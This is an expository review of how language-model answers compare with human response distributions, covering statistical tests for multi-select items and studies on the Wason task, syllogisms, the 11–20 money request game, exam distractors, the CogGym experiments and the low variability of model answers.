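The chi-square test assumes that every count comes from an independent answer. If 100 people select two options each, a table of pooled selections contains 200 counts from only 100 people. *MRCV* (Koziol and Bilder, 2014), which introduces software for multi-select data, explains that this breaks the test's assumptions and notes that many researchers use such tests anyway.

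The resulting error can produce too few false positives or too many. Suppose 100 respondents each select two of four options at random. Nobody can select the same option twice, so the pooled counts vary less than 200 independent answers would. A test at the 5 per cent level then gives a false positive less than 1 per cent of the time, and it will also miss real differences. If there are instead 20 options in two blocks of ten, and each respondent selects one whole block at random, the false positive rate rises to about 8 per cent.

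Koziol and Bilder point out that the result also depends on whether the researcher counts the selected options or the unselected ones. Suppose we collect one answer from each of 100 people and 100 model answers to an item with two options, and each answer may include either option, both or neither.

| | Select A | Select B | Leave out A | Leave out B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
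| Model | 10 | 20 | 90 | 80 |

A chi-square test on the selections gives 6.7 with 1 degree of freedom, which is significant (p = 0.01). The same test on the omissions gives 1.2, which is not significant (p = 0.28), although both tables describe the same answers.

### Tests that work

The simplest remedy is to test each option separately. Every respondent then contributes one count to each test, either "selected" or "not selected", so the ordinary chi-square test is valid. In the example above, the chi-square statistic is 3.9 for both A and B, each with a p-value of 0.048. The researcher then has to correct for running several tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.095 here, so neither option differs significantly.

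In *Lost or found?*, Gregory, Groth and colleagues (2020) used this correction in a survey of how 1,677 researchers and support staff find data. They preferred it to a traditional test because one person could contribute several counts, but warned that it may have missed real associations. The Holm method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives.

Small gaps on many options may be detectable only together. *Methods for Analyzing Multiple Response Categorical Variables (MRCVs)* (Koziol and Bilder, 2024), the manual for the same software, describes a test that compares two or more groups on one multi-select item, the design needed to compare people with a model. The test adds up the chi-square values of all the options. But the options are usually related, so the sum doesn't follow the ordinary chi-square distribution. If respondents always select four options together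 or not at all, the four values are identical, and their sum exceeds the usual 5 per cent threshold about 12 per cent of the time even when the groups don't differ.

A Rao-Scott adjustment corrects for this. Chance makes the sum behave like a weighted sum of independent chi-square values, each with 1 degree of freedom. The weights λ depend on how the options are related, and the researcher estimates them from the data. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) describes the same problem in surveys with complicated sampling schemes, for which Rao and Scott developed their corrections. Bilder and Loughin adapted the second-order version to multiple-response data. It rescales the sum and changes the degrees of freedom:

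adjusted χ² = χ² × Σλ / Σλ²

adjusted degrees of freedom = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the options are unrelated, all the weights are 1 and the adjustment changes nothing. If four options always go together, the weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The adjustment then divides the sum by four and leaves 1 degree of freedom, which is correct because the four options provide only as much information as one.

Koziol and Bilder show the effect on answers from 279 Kansas pig farmers, who said which of three contaminants they test for and which of four methods they use to store waste. The two multi-select questions give 12 pairs of options, whose chi-square values add up to 64.0. The adjustment reduces this to 36.2 and the degrees of freedom from 12 to 6.8. The association remains highly significant, as it does with the Bonferroni correction. That correction raises the p-value for one pair, testing for nitrogen and storing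 waste in a lagoon, from 0.03 to 0.32.

None of these tests would detect the difference between a group that picks AB or CD and one that picks AC or BD, because they compare only selection rates. A permutation test on patterns would, if the researcher keeps each respondent's selections together when shuffling. With 20 people and 20 model answers split exactly as in the example, only six of about 138 billion possible shuffles give a JSD of 1. Shuffling single selections instead would break up the patterns and repeat the mistake of the pooled test.

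Koziol and Bilder's software offers a bootstrap that also keeps the selections in each answer together. It draws whole answers at random with replacement from the combined data and assigns them to groups of the original sizes.

### Many patterns and few respondents

The number of patterns doubles with each extra option, so most cells of the table are soon empty. Ten options give 1,024 patterns. Suppose all are equally common in a population, and a researcher compares two groups of 100 people from it. About nine in ten answers in one group would have no match in the other, and JSD would average about 0.9 bits by chance alone. In the same way, 100 answers from a model that matched the population perfectly would look almost completely different from the answers of 100 people.

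Real answers usually concentrate on fewer patterns, which reduces the problem. But even with only four options, if all 16 patterns are fairly common, chance produces an average JSD of about 0.05 bits with 100 answers on each side. That is five times the average for a four-option item that allows only one answer.

A permutation test remains valid in a sparse table, because the shuffled data are just as sparse, but it may detect only very large differences. The researcher can merge rare patterns into an "other" category, preferably before seeing which patterns the model gives, or compare only the selection rates and the patterns that a theory predicts. Running the model more times doesn't solve the problem, because the human data stay sparse.

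### Getting the distribution from a model

Repeated sampling gives a model's response patterns directly, since each run produces a whole set of options. Token probabilities are harder to use. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied these probabilities in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, using Llama 3 models that labelled texts with the emotions or moral values they express, where several labels could apply to one text.

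The human selection rate for each label was the share of annotators who chose it. The paper notes that labels are correlated in practice, but its measure ignores this, so a model could score perfectly while combining labels in ways that no annotator did. The human rates were also rough. The texts about moral values had three annotators each, so a rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

A model's probabilities for its next label can't serve as selection rates, because they add up to one. If every annotator chose both joy and surprise, both rates would be 100 per cent, but the model has to divide its probability between the two. Larger models and those with extra training wrote one label at a time, putting nearly all the probability on a single label at each step. The second most probable label at one step was often not the label written next. On one set of tweets, even when a model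 gave a second label, it differed from the second most probable label at the first step in 48 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Ma and colleagues estimated selection rates in several ways. The table shows the absolute differences from the human rates, summed over all labels, for Llama 3 70B and BERT, a much smaller and older model that they trained on human labels.

| Method | Emotions | Moral values |
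|---|---|---|
| Labels that Llama lists, counted as 100% | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| Highest probability for each label at any step | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Asking about each label separately | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Asking Llama to choose between pairs of labels | 2.64 | 2.11 |
| BERT, trained on human labels | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Taking the highest probability at any step was the best method that needed no training, but on emotions it was barely better than using the listed labels. It did much better on negative log-likelihood, a measure that heavily penalises giving almost no probability to a label that annotators chose. BERT's distance was about half that of the best untrained method, so training on human labels helped far more than a better way of reading the probabilities. Asking about each label separately also can't show which labels the model would select together, a drawback that doesn't appear in the table.

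### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason's well-known reasoning problem is naturally a multi-select item. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if the letter is D, the number is 3.

The correct answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if its other side isn't a 3, and the 7 card breaks it if its other side is a D. The 3 card can't break the rule, whatever is on the back. Most people choose D but are much more likely to add 3 than 7. Fewer than 10 per cent typically give the correct answer when the rule is arbitrary, like this one.

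Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of the problem to people and to five models that are now old. Some rules were realistic (clients who go skydiving must have a parachute) and others were arbitrary (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion). Respondents had to select exactly two cards, which left six possible patterns instead of 16. Several hundred British participants, tested in 2023, did not score significantly above chance overall but did better on realistic rules. The models also did better on realistic rules, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant.

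The errors differed more. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a regression to the choice of pattern, and its coefficients imply the following percentages for arbitrary rules. The cards are labelled as in Wason's example, and the human column excludes the slowest 15 per cent of participants, who were more accurate.

| Cards selected | People | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and 3 | 62 | 35 | 21 |
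| D and 7 (correct) | 4 | 26 | 36 |
| D and F | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| F and 3 | 4 | 24 | 23 |
| F and 7 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 and 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are approximate because the regression assumes that realistic content shifts everyone's choices in the same way. The total variation distance from people is 0.45 for GPT-3.5 and 0.59 for PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L's higher accuracy explains only part of its distance, which is still 0.48 when the correct pair is left out.

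The number of cards selected does not distinguish PaLM 2-L from people here, because every respondent selected two. Selection rates would show that PaLM 2-L chose F more often than people did (43 per cent against 28), but only the combinations of cards show that the errors involving F differed. People who chose F usually paired it with D, as if checking both letters, while PaLM 2-L usually paired it with a number.

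However, the researchers took each model's top-scoring answer to each version of a problem, so the model percentages describe variation across problems, while the human percentages also reflect differences between people. They scored each answer by comparing its probability after the question with its probability without the question. When they used the raw probability instead, the models' errors changed considerably and in some cases came closer to people's.

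In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) let models select any number of cards. They gave nine open-weight models 80 problems with arbitrary rules and 80 with deontic rules, which state what someone must or must not do, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room". An answer counted as correct only if it contained both of the right cards and no others. Every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. Qwen3-32B solved 99 per cent of the deontic problems and 60 per cent of the arbitrary ones. Psychologists have found a similar advantage in people, but this study had no human participants.

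They also tested two explanations of the usual error. People may choose D and 3 because they look for cases that confirm the rule, or because they pick the cards that the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. Adding "not" to the rule separates these explanations. If the rule says that the visitor must not enter, the card for staying outside fits the rule, but the rule mentions the card for entering. On rules about obligation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose the card that fitted the second half of the rule 52.5 per cent of the time when the rule mentioned it, and 7.5 per cent when it didn't. This supports matching bias, since a search for confirming cases would lead to that card either way.

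The evidence is weaker for the other reasoning models. On rules about obligation, they made almost no errors, so they showed little bias. On arbitrary rules, all four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, chose this unnecessary card 2.5 to 20 percentage points more often when the rule didn't mention it, which is the opposite of what matching bias predicts.

Abe and colleagues report accuracy and the selection rate of each card, but not the share of each pattern. Selection rates alone don't determine those shares. Suppose a model always selects D, never selects F, and selects 3 in 60 per cent of its answers and 7 in 40 per cent. It might give the correct answer, D and 7, in 40 per cent of cases and answer D and 3 in the rest. Or it might never answer correctly, selecting D alone in 40 per cent of cases, D and 3 in 20 per cent, and D, 3 and 7 in 40 per cent.

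Combining the rates with accuracy can narrow this down. On arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b got 24 of 80 problems wrong. It always selected the card corresponding to D and missed the one corresponding to 7 only four times, so in the other 20 errors it selected both correct cards and at least one more. Gemma 3 4B got 66 of the 80 obligation problems wrong and left out the card corresponding to 7 each time. Counting the cards would also separate the two models, since gpt-oss-120b selected 2.2 on average in these sets and Gemma 3 4B selected 1.3. Lampinen and colleagues' participants had to select two cards, so their results can't show whether people would add or omit cards in the same way.

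## What have comparisons on reasoning problems found?

On the Wason selection task, models made some of the same errors as people but often chose different combinations of cards. On other reasoning problems, too, models share several well-known human errors, but the gap between their answers and people's is usually much larger than it would be between two groups of people.

### Syllogisms

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared people with PaLM 2, a family of Google models released that year. The human answers came from an online experiment in which 139 people responded once to each of the 64 pairs of premises, choosing among nine possible responses. For the models, the researchers filled in each pair with 30 different sets of nouns, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, making 1,920 problems. They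 told four PaLM 2 models of different sizes to think step by step, sampled 30 replies to each problem and kept the most frequent conclusion.

A model's distribution for one pair of premises consists of 30 answers to 30 differently worded problems. It shows how much the model's answer depends on the nouns, while the human distribution mostly shows how people differ from one another.

A valid conclusion follows from 27 of the 64 pairs of premises. On these 27, people were right about half the time, and the best model, which was the second largest, was right about three-quarters of the time. The pairs that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved some that most people get wrong. For example, "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are not chemists. People did barely better than chance on this pair, while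 the two largest models did much better.

Eisape and colleagues correlated the share of answers that people gave to each conclusion with the share that models gave. The correlation was fairly high for all four models and highest for the most accurate one, although one might expect greater accuracy to make a model less like people. A perfectly logical reasoner that picks at random among the valid conclusions correlates relatively weakly with people because it makes none of their mistakes, so the models must have matched some of those mistakes as well as the correct answers.

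Some of the shared mistakes are fallacies, in which people largely agree on a wrong conclusion. To find them, the researchers fitted a line relating accuracy to entropy and looked for pairs of premises that fell far from it, with low accuracy and low entropy. The three most extreme pairs for people were also outliers for the models. One of them is "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", which has the same logical form as the hardest valid pair in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's data. Only 3 per cent of people drew the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. Most concluded that no artists are chemists. The models also rarely drew the correct conclusion, and larger models were less accurate.

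The order of the terms also influenced people and models. When the premises go from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that start with artists, such as "some artists are chemists", to logically equivalent ones that start with chemists. All four models had the same preference, somewhat more strongly than people did.

The models and people differed most in how often they answered "nothing follows", which is correct for 37 of the 64 pairs. People are reluctant to give this answer, but the models almost never gave it, so their accuracy on these pairs was close to zero. Eisape and colleagues left these pairs out of most of their analyses, so the similarities they report mainly concern problems with a valid conclusion. Including all 64 pairs would make the models look less human.

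Part of this difference came from the elicitation method. The researchers also asked the models whether each conclusion was valid, one at a time, and counted the answer as "nothing follows" if no conclusion had a probability above one half. The models then gave that response on a substantial share of the problems. Of the three methods tried, this one also produced the highest correlation with people's answers, although step-by-step reasoning was more accurate on the 27 valid pairs.

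### Comparing the models with a program that imitates people

Eisape and colleagues also compared PaLM 2 with mReasoner, a program based on the theory that people reason with mental models. Given "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", the program might build a model of three people: one who has all three jobs, one who is an artist and a baker, and one who is an artist. It concludes that some artists are chemists. It may then search for a counterexample, for instance by replacing the first person with two people, one an artist and a baker and the other a chemist and a baker. The conclusion no longer holds, so the program changes its answer to "nothing follows".

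Four settings control how many people the program represents, how varied they are, how often it searches for a counterexample, and whether it then weakens or drops its conclusion. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, of which 923 finished in time. They described each version by 216 numbers, its answer shares for the eight conclusions on each of the 27 valid pairs, and looked for the main dimensions along which the versions differed. A single dimension accounted for 77 per cent of the variation and mostly reflected how often the program searched for counterexamples.

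Larger PaLM 2 models were further along this dimension, as were versions of the program that check their conclusions more often. Those versions are also more accurate, so the result might have reflected accuracy alone. To rule this out, the researchers removed all correct answers and rescaled the rest. The larger models' errors still looked more like those of a program that checks its conclusions.

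The finding did not hold for Meta's Llama 2 models once the researchers removed the correct answers. The models were about as accurate as people overall, but they failed on some pairs that people find easy, such as "some artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", and solved others that people find hard.

The models tested are now old, and none had extra training to match human preferences. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that later models excel at the logical form of syllogisms but struggle to judge whether a conclusion is plausible. People tend to have the opposite problem, because a believable conclusion can persuade them even when it doesn't follow. The fallacies that PaLM 2 shared with people may therefore be less common in newer models.

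### The 11–20 money request game

Syllogisms have correct answers, but in many games the best choice depends on what the other player does. In the 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20.

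The game measures how many steps ahead a player reasons. Asking for 20 takes no thought about the other player and counts as level 0. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which is level 1. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on down to 11.

No pair of fixed choices is stable, as *General Social Agents* (2025) points out. The best reply to any number above 11 is one less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. Two fully rational players would have to choose at random, with probabilities that make every number they use earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20, and asking for n earns n plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for n + 1. The probabilities must therefore satisfy

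P(n + 1) = (20 − n) / 20

This gives 5 per cent for 20, 10 per cent for 19, and so on until the total reaches 100 per cent at 15. The table compares this equilibrium, in percentages, with the answers of the 108 people in the original experiment and those of GPT-4.

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
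| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The model's answers come from *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024), which ran the game 1,000 times in separate sessions with each of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the larger models nearly always asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with answers more spread out than people's. Against these 108 people, asking for 17 would have earned 23 shekels on average and asking for 19 only 20.2, so GPT-4's choice was also a poor prediction of what people do.

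In a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles, all eight distributions differed significantly from people's. Gao and colleagues report a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.5025 for GPT-4. Natural logarithms give this value for a model that always chooses 19 when 12 per cent of people do, so their figures are in nats. The table converts some of them to bits, so that the maximum is 1.

| Model | JSD from people, in bits |
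|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 |
| Centaur | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with access to the original study | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 trained on the human answers | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o trained on the human answers | 0.02 |

For comparison, giving each of the ten numbers an equal share would score about 0.20. None of the eight original models did that well, and neither did Centaur, even though it was trained on other psychology experiments. Centaur's answers were varied, however, and much closer to people's than GPT-4's were.

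The only model that did not differ significantly from people was GPT-4o after further training on the 108 published choices (p = 0.34). With 108 people and 1,000 sessions, sampling noise alone would give a JSD of about 0.02, so GPT-4o came as close as a perfect model would be expected to. But it was tested on the same answers it had learned from, so, as Gao and colleagues say, the result doesn't show that it could predict people's choices in a new game.

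Other attempts to make the models answer more like people had little success. Giving examples of answers with reasons mostly made the models copy the numbers in the examples. Changing the language but not the rules could also change the result. GPT-4 always asked for 19 in English and almost always for 20 in Chinese.

The researchers also recruited 143 Americans and gave the models descriptions of them, such as their age, income and education. These descriptions did not make the models' answers more varied or more humanlike. The Americans reasoned less deeply than the original participants, so the gap between a model and people in this game depends partly on which people play it.

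The results also depend on when one asks the model. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment six months later and described the changes as small. That description fits GPT-4, which still always asked for 19, but not Claude 3 Sonnet, which went from nearly always asking for 20 to nearly always asking for 19. The JSD between Claude 3 Sonnet's two sets of answers was 0.60 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. The two runs would have led to different conclusions about that model's level of reasoning.

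### Changing the rules and checking for memorised experiments

Gao and colleagues used two variants from the original study, because a model could match people in one version of the game without responding to the rules as they do. In the cycle variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. *General Social Agents* explains that this leaves the equilibrium unchanged, because rational players never ask for 11. Any change in behaviour must therefore have another cause. People asked for 19 more often and reasoned less deeply overall. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers as before, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12, which would be level 8.

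In the costless variant, every number below 20 pays the same 17 shekels before any bonus, so choosing a lower one costs nothing extra. People's choices hardly changed, but the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed markedly. In the other variant, people's choices changed but some models' answers did not.

The models' explanations suggest that some misunderstood the game. Both Claude 3 models sometimes wrote that asking for one shekel more than the other player would earn the bonus. A choice of 20 based on that mistake isn't evidence of level-0 reasoning. But such explanations may not describe what produced the choice. GPT-4 explained its choice of 19 as a way to avoid losses, but it also chose 19 in the costless variant, where a lower number would have cost nothing extra.

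Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in a better-known game, the beauty contest, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. To see whether memory might explain the difference, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to state the rules of both games. The models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the money request game. This supports the suspicion that the earlier successes came partly from familiarity, but only indirectly, because a model may be able to state a game's rules without having been trained on how people played it, or may have been trained on those results without being able to state the rules.

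Later work suggests that the mismatch may have reversed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that larger models reason more deeply, and that beyond some size they move towards the equilibrium and away from human behaviour. They also respond to the general type of game but not its particular structure, much as GPT-4 ignored the variants. These results come from other games, including the beauty contest, so they don't show how newer models would play the original 11–20 game.

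A single choice can't show whether a model reasons shallowly or merely expects the other player to do so. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses prompts that describe how deeply the other players reason and varies that depth over ten levels, which could separate the two explanations. One of its four games is a version of the money request game for five players in a ring.

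### Do models fall for the same wrong options in exams?

Exam data come from far more people than most psychology experiments. Liu and colleagues found that models' wrong answers often match the students' most common wrong answer, but how often depends on how the researchers present the questions. They matched 49 to 59 per cent of the time when the models saw all four options and picked a letter, but only 39 to 44 per cent of the time, not far above chance, when the researchers scored the text of each option separately. The correlation with students' choices among the wrong options also roughly halved.

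Liu and colleagues also report an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. With letters, the models scored 0.73 to 0.80. For comparison, picking a wrong option at random would score 0.72 on average in the paper's example, where students choose the three wrong options 30, 20 and 15 per cent of the time. The paper gives no chance level for its real questions, so the percentages above are easier to interpret.

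In a stricter test, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared students' answers to each question with the probabilities that 18 open models gave to its four options. There were 549 questions on reading, history and economics from a national assessment of American pupils, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. The study averaged the models' results over four rotated orders of the options.

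The larger models put nearly all their probability on one option. To bring each model as close to the students as possible, the researchers fitted its temperature separately for each subject and grade or exam level. They measured the remaining gap by Kullback-Leibler divergence and compared it with that of a simple baseline. The baseline gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest evenly among the three wrong options. They also fitted this probability to the students' answers. The baseline uses the answer key but no information about which wrong answers are tempting.

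Only a few very large models significantly beat this baseline, and only on the easiest set of Cambridge questions. The models were often good at finding the right answer, but their probabilities for the wrong answers were no more useful than splitting the probability evenly among them.

This result and Liu and colleagues' can both be true, because a model can identify the most common mistake and still match the students' distribution poorly. Suppose students who answer incorrectly choose the three wrong options 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A model that puts 90 per cent of its probability for wrong answers on the most popular one, and 5 per cent on each of the others, identifies the main mistake. But it is far too confident, so its divergence from the students is 0.52 bits, compared with 0.29 for an even split. A higher temperature reduces this problem, but one setting can't suit every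 question. Liu and colleagues' percentages also include only questions that the model got wrong (435 of 3,202 for Qwen2.5-72B), while Säuberli and colleagues included all questions.

A model might still be useful for designing tests if the same questions were hard for it and for students. Säuberli and colleagues correlated each model's probability for the correct answer with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were highest on the easiest Cambridge set, at 0.32 to 0.56, and generally weaker elsewhere.

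They also compared the models with an imaginary pupil of average ability. Test designers describe a question by how sharply it separates strong from weak pupils (a), how hard it is (b), and how often a very weak pupil would guess it correctly (c). With ability measured so that the average is zero, the average pupil's chance of answering correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(ab))

This prediction had a correlation close to 1 with the actual share of pupils who answered correctly. The models' correlations were low, and on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds they were significantly negative, so the models were more confident on questions that pupils found harder. The models resembled one another much more than they did pupils.

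### When a less confident model looks more human

Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, compared three models with students who took Brazil's national secondary-school exam in 2022. The exam has five options per question and covers languages, humanities, natural sciences and mathematics. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, which was trained on Portuguese text.

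GPT-3.5 was the closest to students in all four subjects by Jensen-Shannon distance, although GPT-4 was more accurate in three of them. Locatelli and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 was less confident. It gave its most probable option an average probability of 75 per cent, compared with 83 for MariTalk and 90 for GPT-4. Students rarely all choose the same answer, so a model that spreads its probability more widely will tend to match them better, whether or not it predicts which mistakes they make. A baseline like Säuberli and colleagues' would show how much of GPT-3.5's advantage came only from spreading its probability more widely.

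In most subjects the models' answers were also more like those of richer students than poorer ones. This seems to reflect accuracy rather than a social bias, since richer students and the models both had more correct answers. The researchers calculated the average probability that a model would give the same answers as each student. For GPT-3.5, the student's accuracy alone explained 89 per cent of the variation in this probability, and adding a measure of family background explained no more.

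This is partly because a model that usually answers correctly must overlap more with students who do the same. In any comparison between groups that differ in accuracy, a model can therefore seem to resemble one group without sharing any of its mistakes.

### CogGym's 258 experiments

Each of these studies covers one kind of problem, and most of the models they tested are old. Wu and colleagues applied the same procedure to 258 experiments from 100 papers, mainly on everyday reasoning about causes, objects, other people and moral questions. They gave 50 models the instructions and materials that the original participants had seen, including images and videos for models that could process them.

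The researchers ran each model ten times on every question to measure the fit of average answers. To compare whole distributions, they instead asked the models to predict the percentage of people who would give each answer. They used Wasserstein distance for ratings and a Jensen-Shannon measure for choices between options, both scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of averages (R², higher is better) | | | |
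| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People compared with people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | | | |
| Best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| People compared with people | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Even spread | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

On text, the best models' predictions were about twice as far from people's answers as two halves of the participants were from each other. On video, the predictions were hardly better than an even spread. These figures measure how well models predict people's answers, and a model's own answers are much less like people's. When the researchers used ten separate runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of its predictions, the median distance on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about the same as for an even spread.

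Larger models fitted people better on text, images and video. Newer models also fitted better, mostly because they tend to be larger. Among open models, once the researchers controlled for size, a later release date made no significant difference to the fit on text or images, but improved it slightly on video.

Centaur did badly here as well. Its R² on text was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Both were trained from the same base model, so Centaur's extra training on human answers did not give it an advantage on these experiments.

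### Is CogGym's gap real?

Old or unreliable human data could make a model look worse than it is, so Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages predicted the original ones with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments. This is a fairer comparison than the 0.93 from splitting the original sample, because a researcher who repeats a study has to find new people. The gap between the model and people is smaller in this comparison but still present.

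Gemini's accuracy varied widely across the 15 experiments. In three of them, it predicted the original results slightly better than the new participants did. In two of the video experiments, its R² was only 0.21 and 0.15, compared with 0.92 and 0.82 for the new participants.

Conversely, models might fit the human data too well because they have read the original papers. The researchers showed the models anonymised materials from 175 experiments and asked for each paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not fit the human data significantly better on experiments where their guesses were closer to the real title (for Gemini, the correlation was 0.11). This is mildly reassuring, although a model could have learned a paper's results without remembering its title.

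A model can also differ from people because it reasons better than they do, as PaLM 2 did on some syllogisms. This doesn't seem to explain much of the gap in CogGym. Only 11 of the 258 experiments came with accuracy figures. In those 11, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 73 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Gemini's answers were also more like people's on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (correlation 0.72), but with so few experiments the strength of this relationship is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.93). Many of the other experiments have no correct answers, so it is unclear what reasoning better than people would mean there.

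In some of the worst mismatches, the models miss something that people consider. In one experiment, participants see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only two people (18 per cent) in a small sample of 11 thought that 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged 41 likely in every run, because all the numbers are odd. People also seem to consider how close a number is to the ones they have seen.

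In another problem, pirates walk straight to where they dig, passing close to a map without picking it up. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rated their knowledge at 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a rating of 28 and GPT-5.2 gave 36. Gemini gave ratings of 80 to 85 in some runs, with responses that mentioned the pirates ignoring the map, and 20 to 30 in others.

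Wu and colleagues chose these examples because the models did so badly on them, so the examples aren't typical. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 generally matched people's answers well or badly in the same experiments, so switching from one company's model to another's is unlikely to fix a poor match.

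## Why are model answers less varied than human answers, and can this be changed?

A model asked the same question repeatedly often gives nearly the same answer, whereas people's answers differ. Recent studies have found this in everyday inferences, personal dilemmas, a learning game and many legal questions. In *CogGym*, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the spread of people's answers fairly well, but the spread of its own answers over ten runs was about as far from people's as an even spread across the possible answers would be. The main suspected cause is the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Further training on human answers can partly reverse the effect.

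### Everyday inferences

Kamath and colleagues built their 210 inferences from 105 problems in an older test of common sense. Each problem describes a situation and asks which of two possible effects is more likely. In one, a drought has hit a region, and either the crops perished or the water became contaminated. The researchers split each problem in two, so that people rated each effect separately on the scale from 0 to 100.

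People's ratings of an item usually clustered around a single value. A statistical test found no clear evidence of a second cluster on any item, although with at most 30 ratings per item it could have missed some. So people differed by degree, whereas they had split into camps over whether swatting has to be forceful. They differed most on items with a median rating near the middle of the scale, and they never closely agreed that an effect was moderately likely.

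The researchers then gave each item 30 times to eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' ratings were close to people's on items that people considered very likely or very unlikely. On the items in between, the models seldom gave middling ratings, so both the medians and the spread of their ratings differed from people's. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on every one of the 210 items, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's.

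Wasserstein distances between models and people were therefore largest where people disagreed. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model always gives the same rating, its distance from people is the average gap between that rating and each person's. Suppose five people rate an item 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The best single rating is 50, which is 16 points away on average. If they rate another item 90, 95, 95, 98 and 100, a constant 95 is only 2.6 points away. But arithmetic doesn't explain why the models' medians also differed from people's. The new participants' ratings of 30 items were about equally close to the original ratings on every kind of item.

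Although the models' final ratings hardly varied, the length of their reasoning partly reflected how much people disagreed about an item. Gemini 3 wrote longer chains of reasoning for items on which people's ratings varied more (a rank correlation of 0.50). The correlation was weaker for the other models.

### Temperature, personas, reasoning effort and pooling

Kamath and colleagues tested whether four changes would bring the models' answers closer to people's. They tried the first three on the 30 items that new participants had rated.

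Raising the temperature made the ratings more varied, and for some models it reduced the distance between their ratings and people's. But many responses turned into endless strings of random tokens before the ratings became as varied as people's. This is probably because the temperature applies to every token, so a setting high enough to change the final number also puts unlikely words into the reasoning before it.

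For the second change, the researchers gave the model a different persona in each of the 30 runs. Some personas gave details such as age, job and home town, like a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit nearing retirement, while others described a personality. Some models' ratings became slightly more varied, but none varied as much as the human ratings. This isn't surprising, since a job or a home town has little bearing on how to rate the effect of a drought.

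Raising reasoning effort from low to high hardly changed the spread of the ratings either, and it did not significantly change any model's median rating on any of the 30 items.

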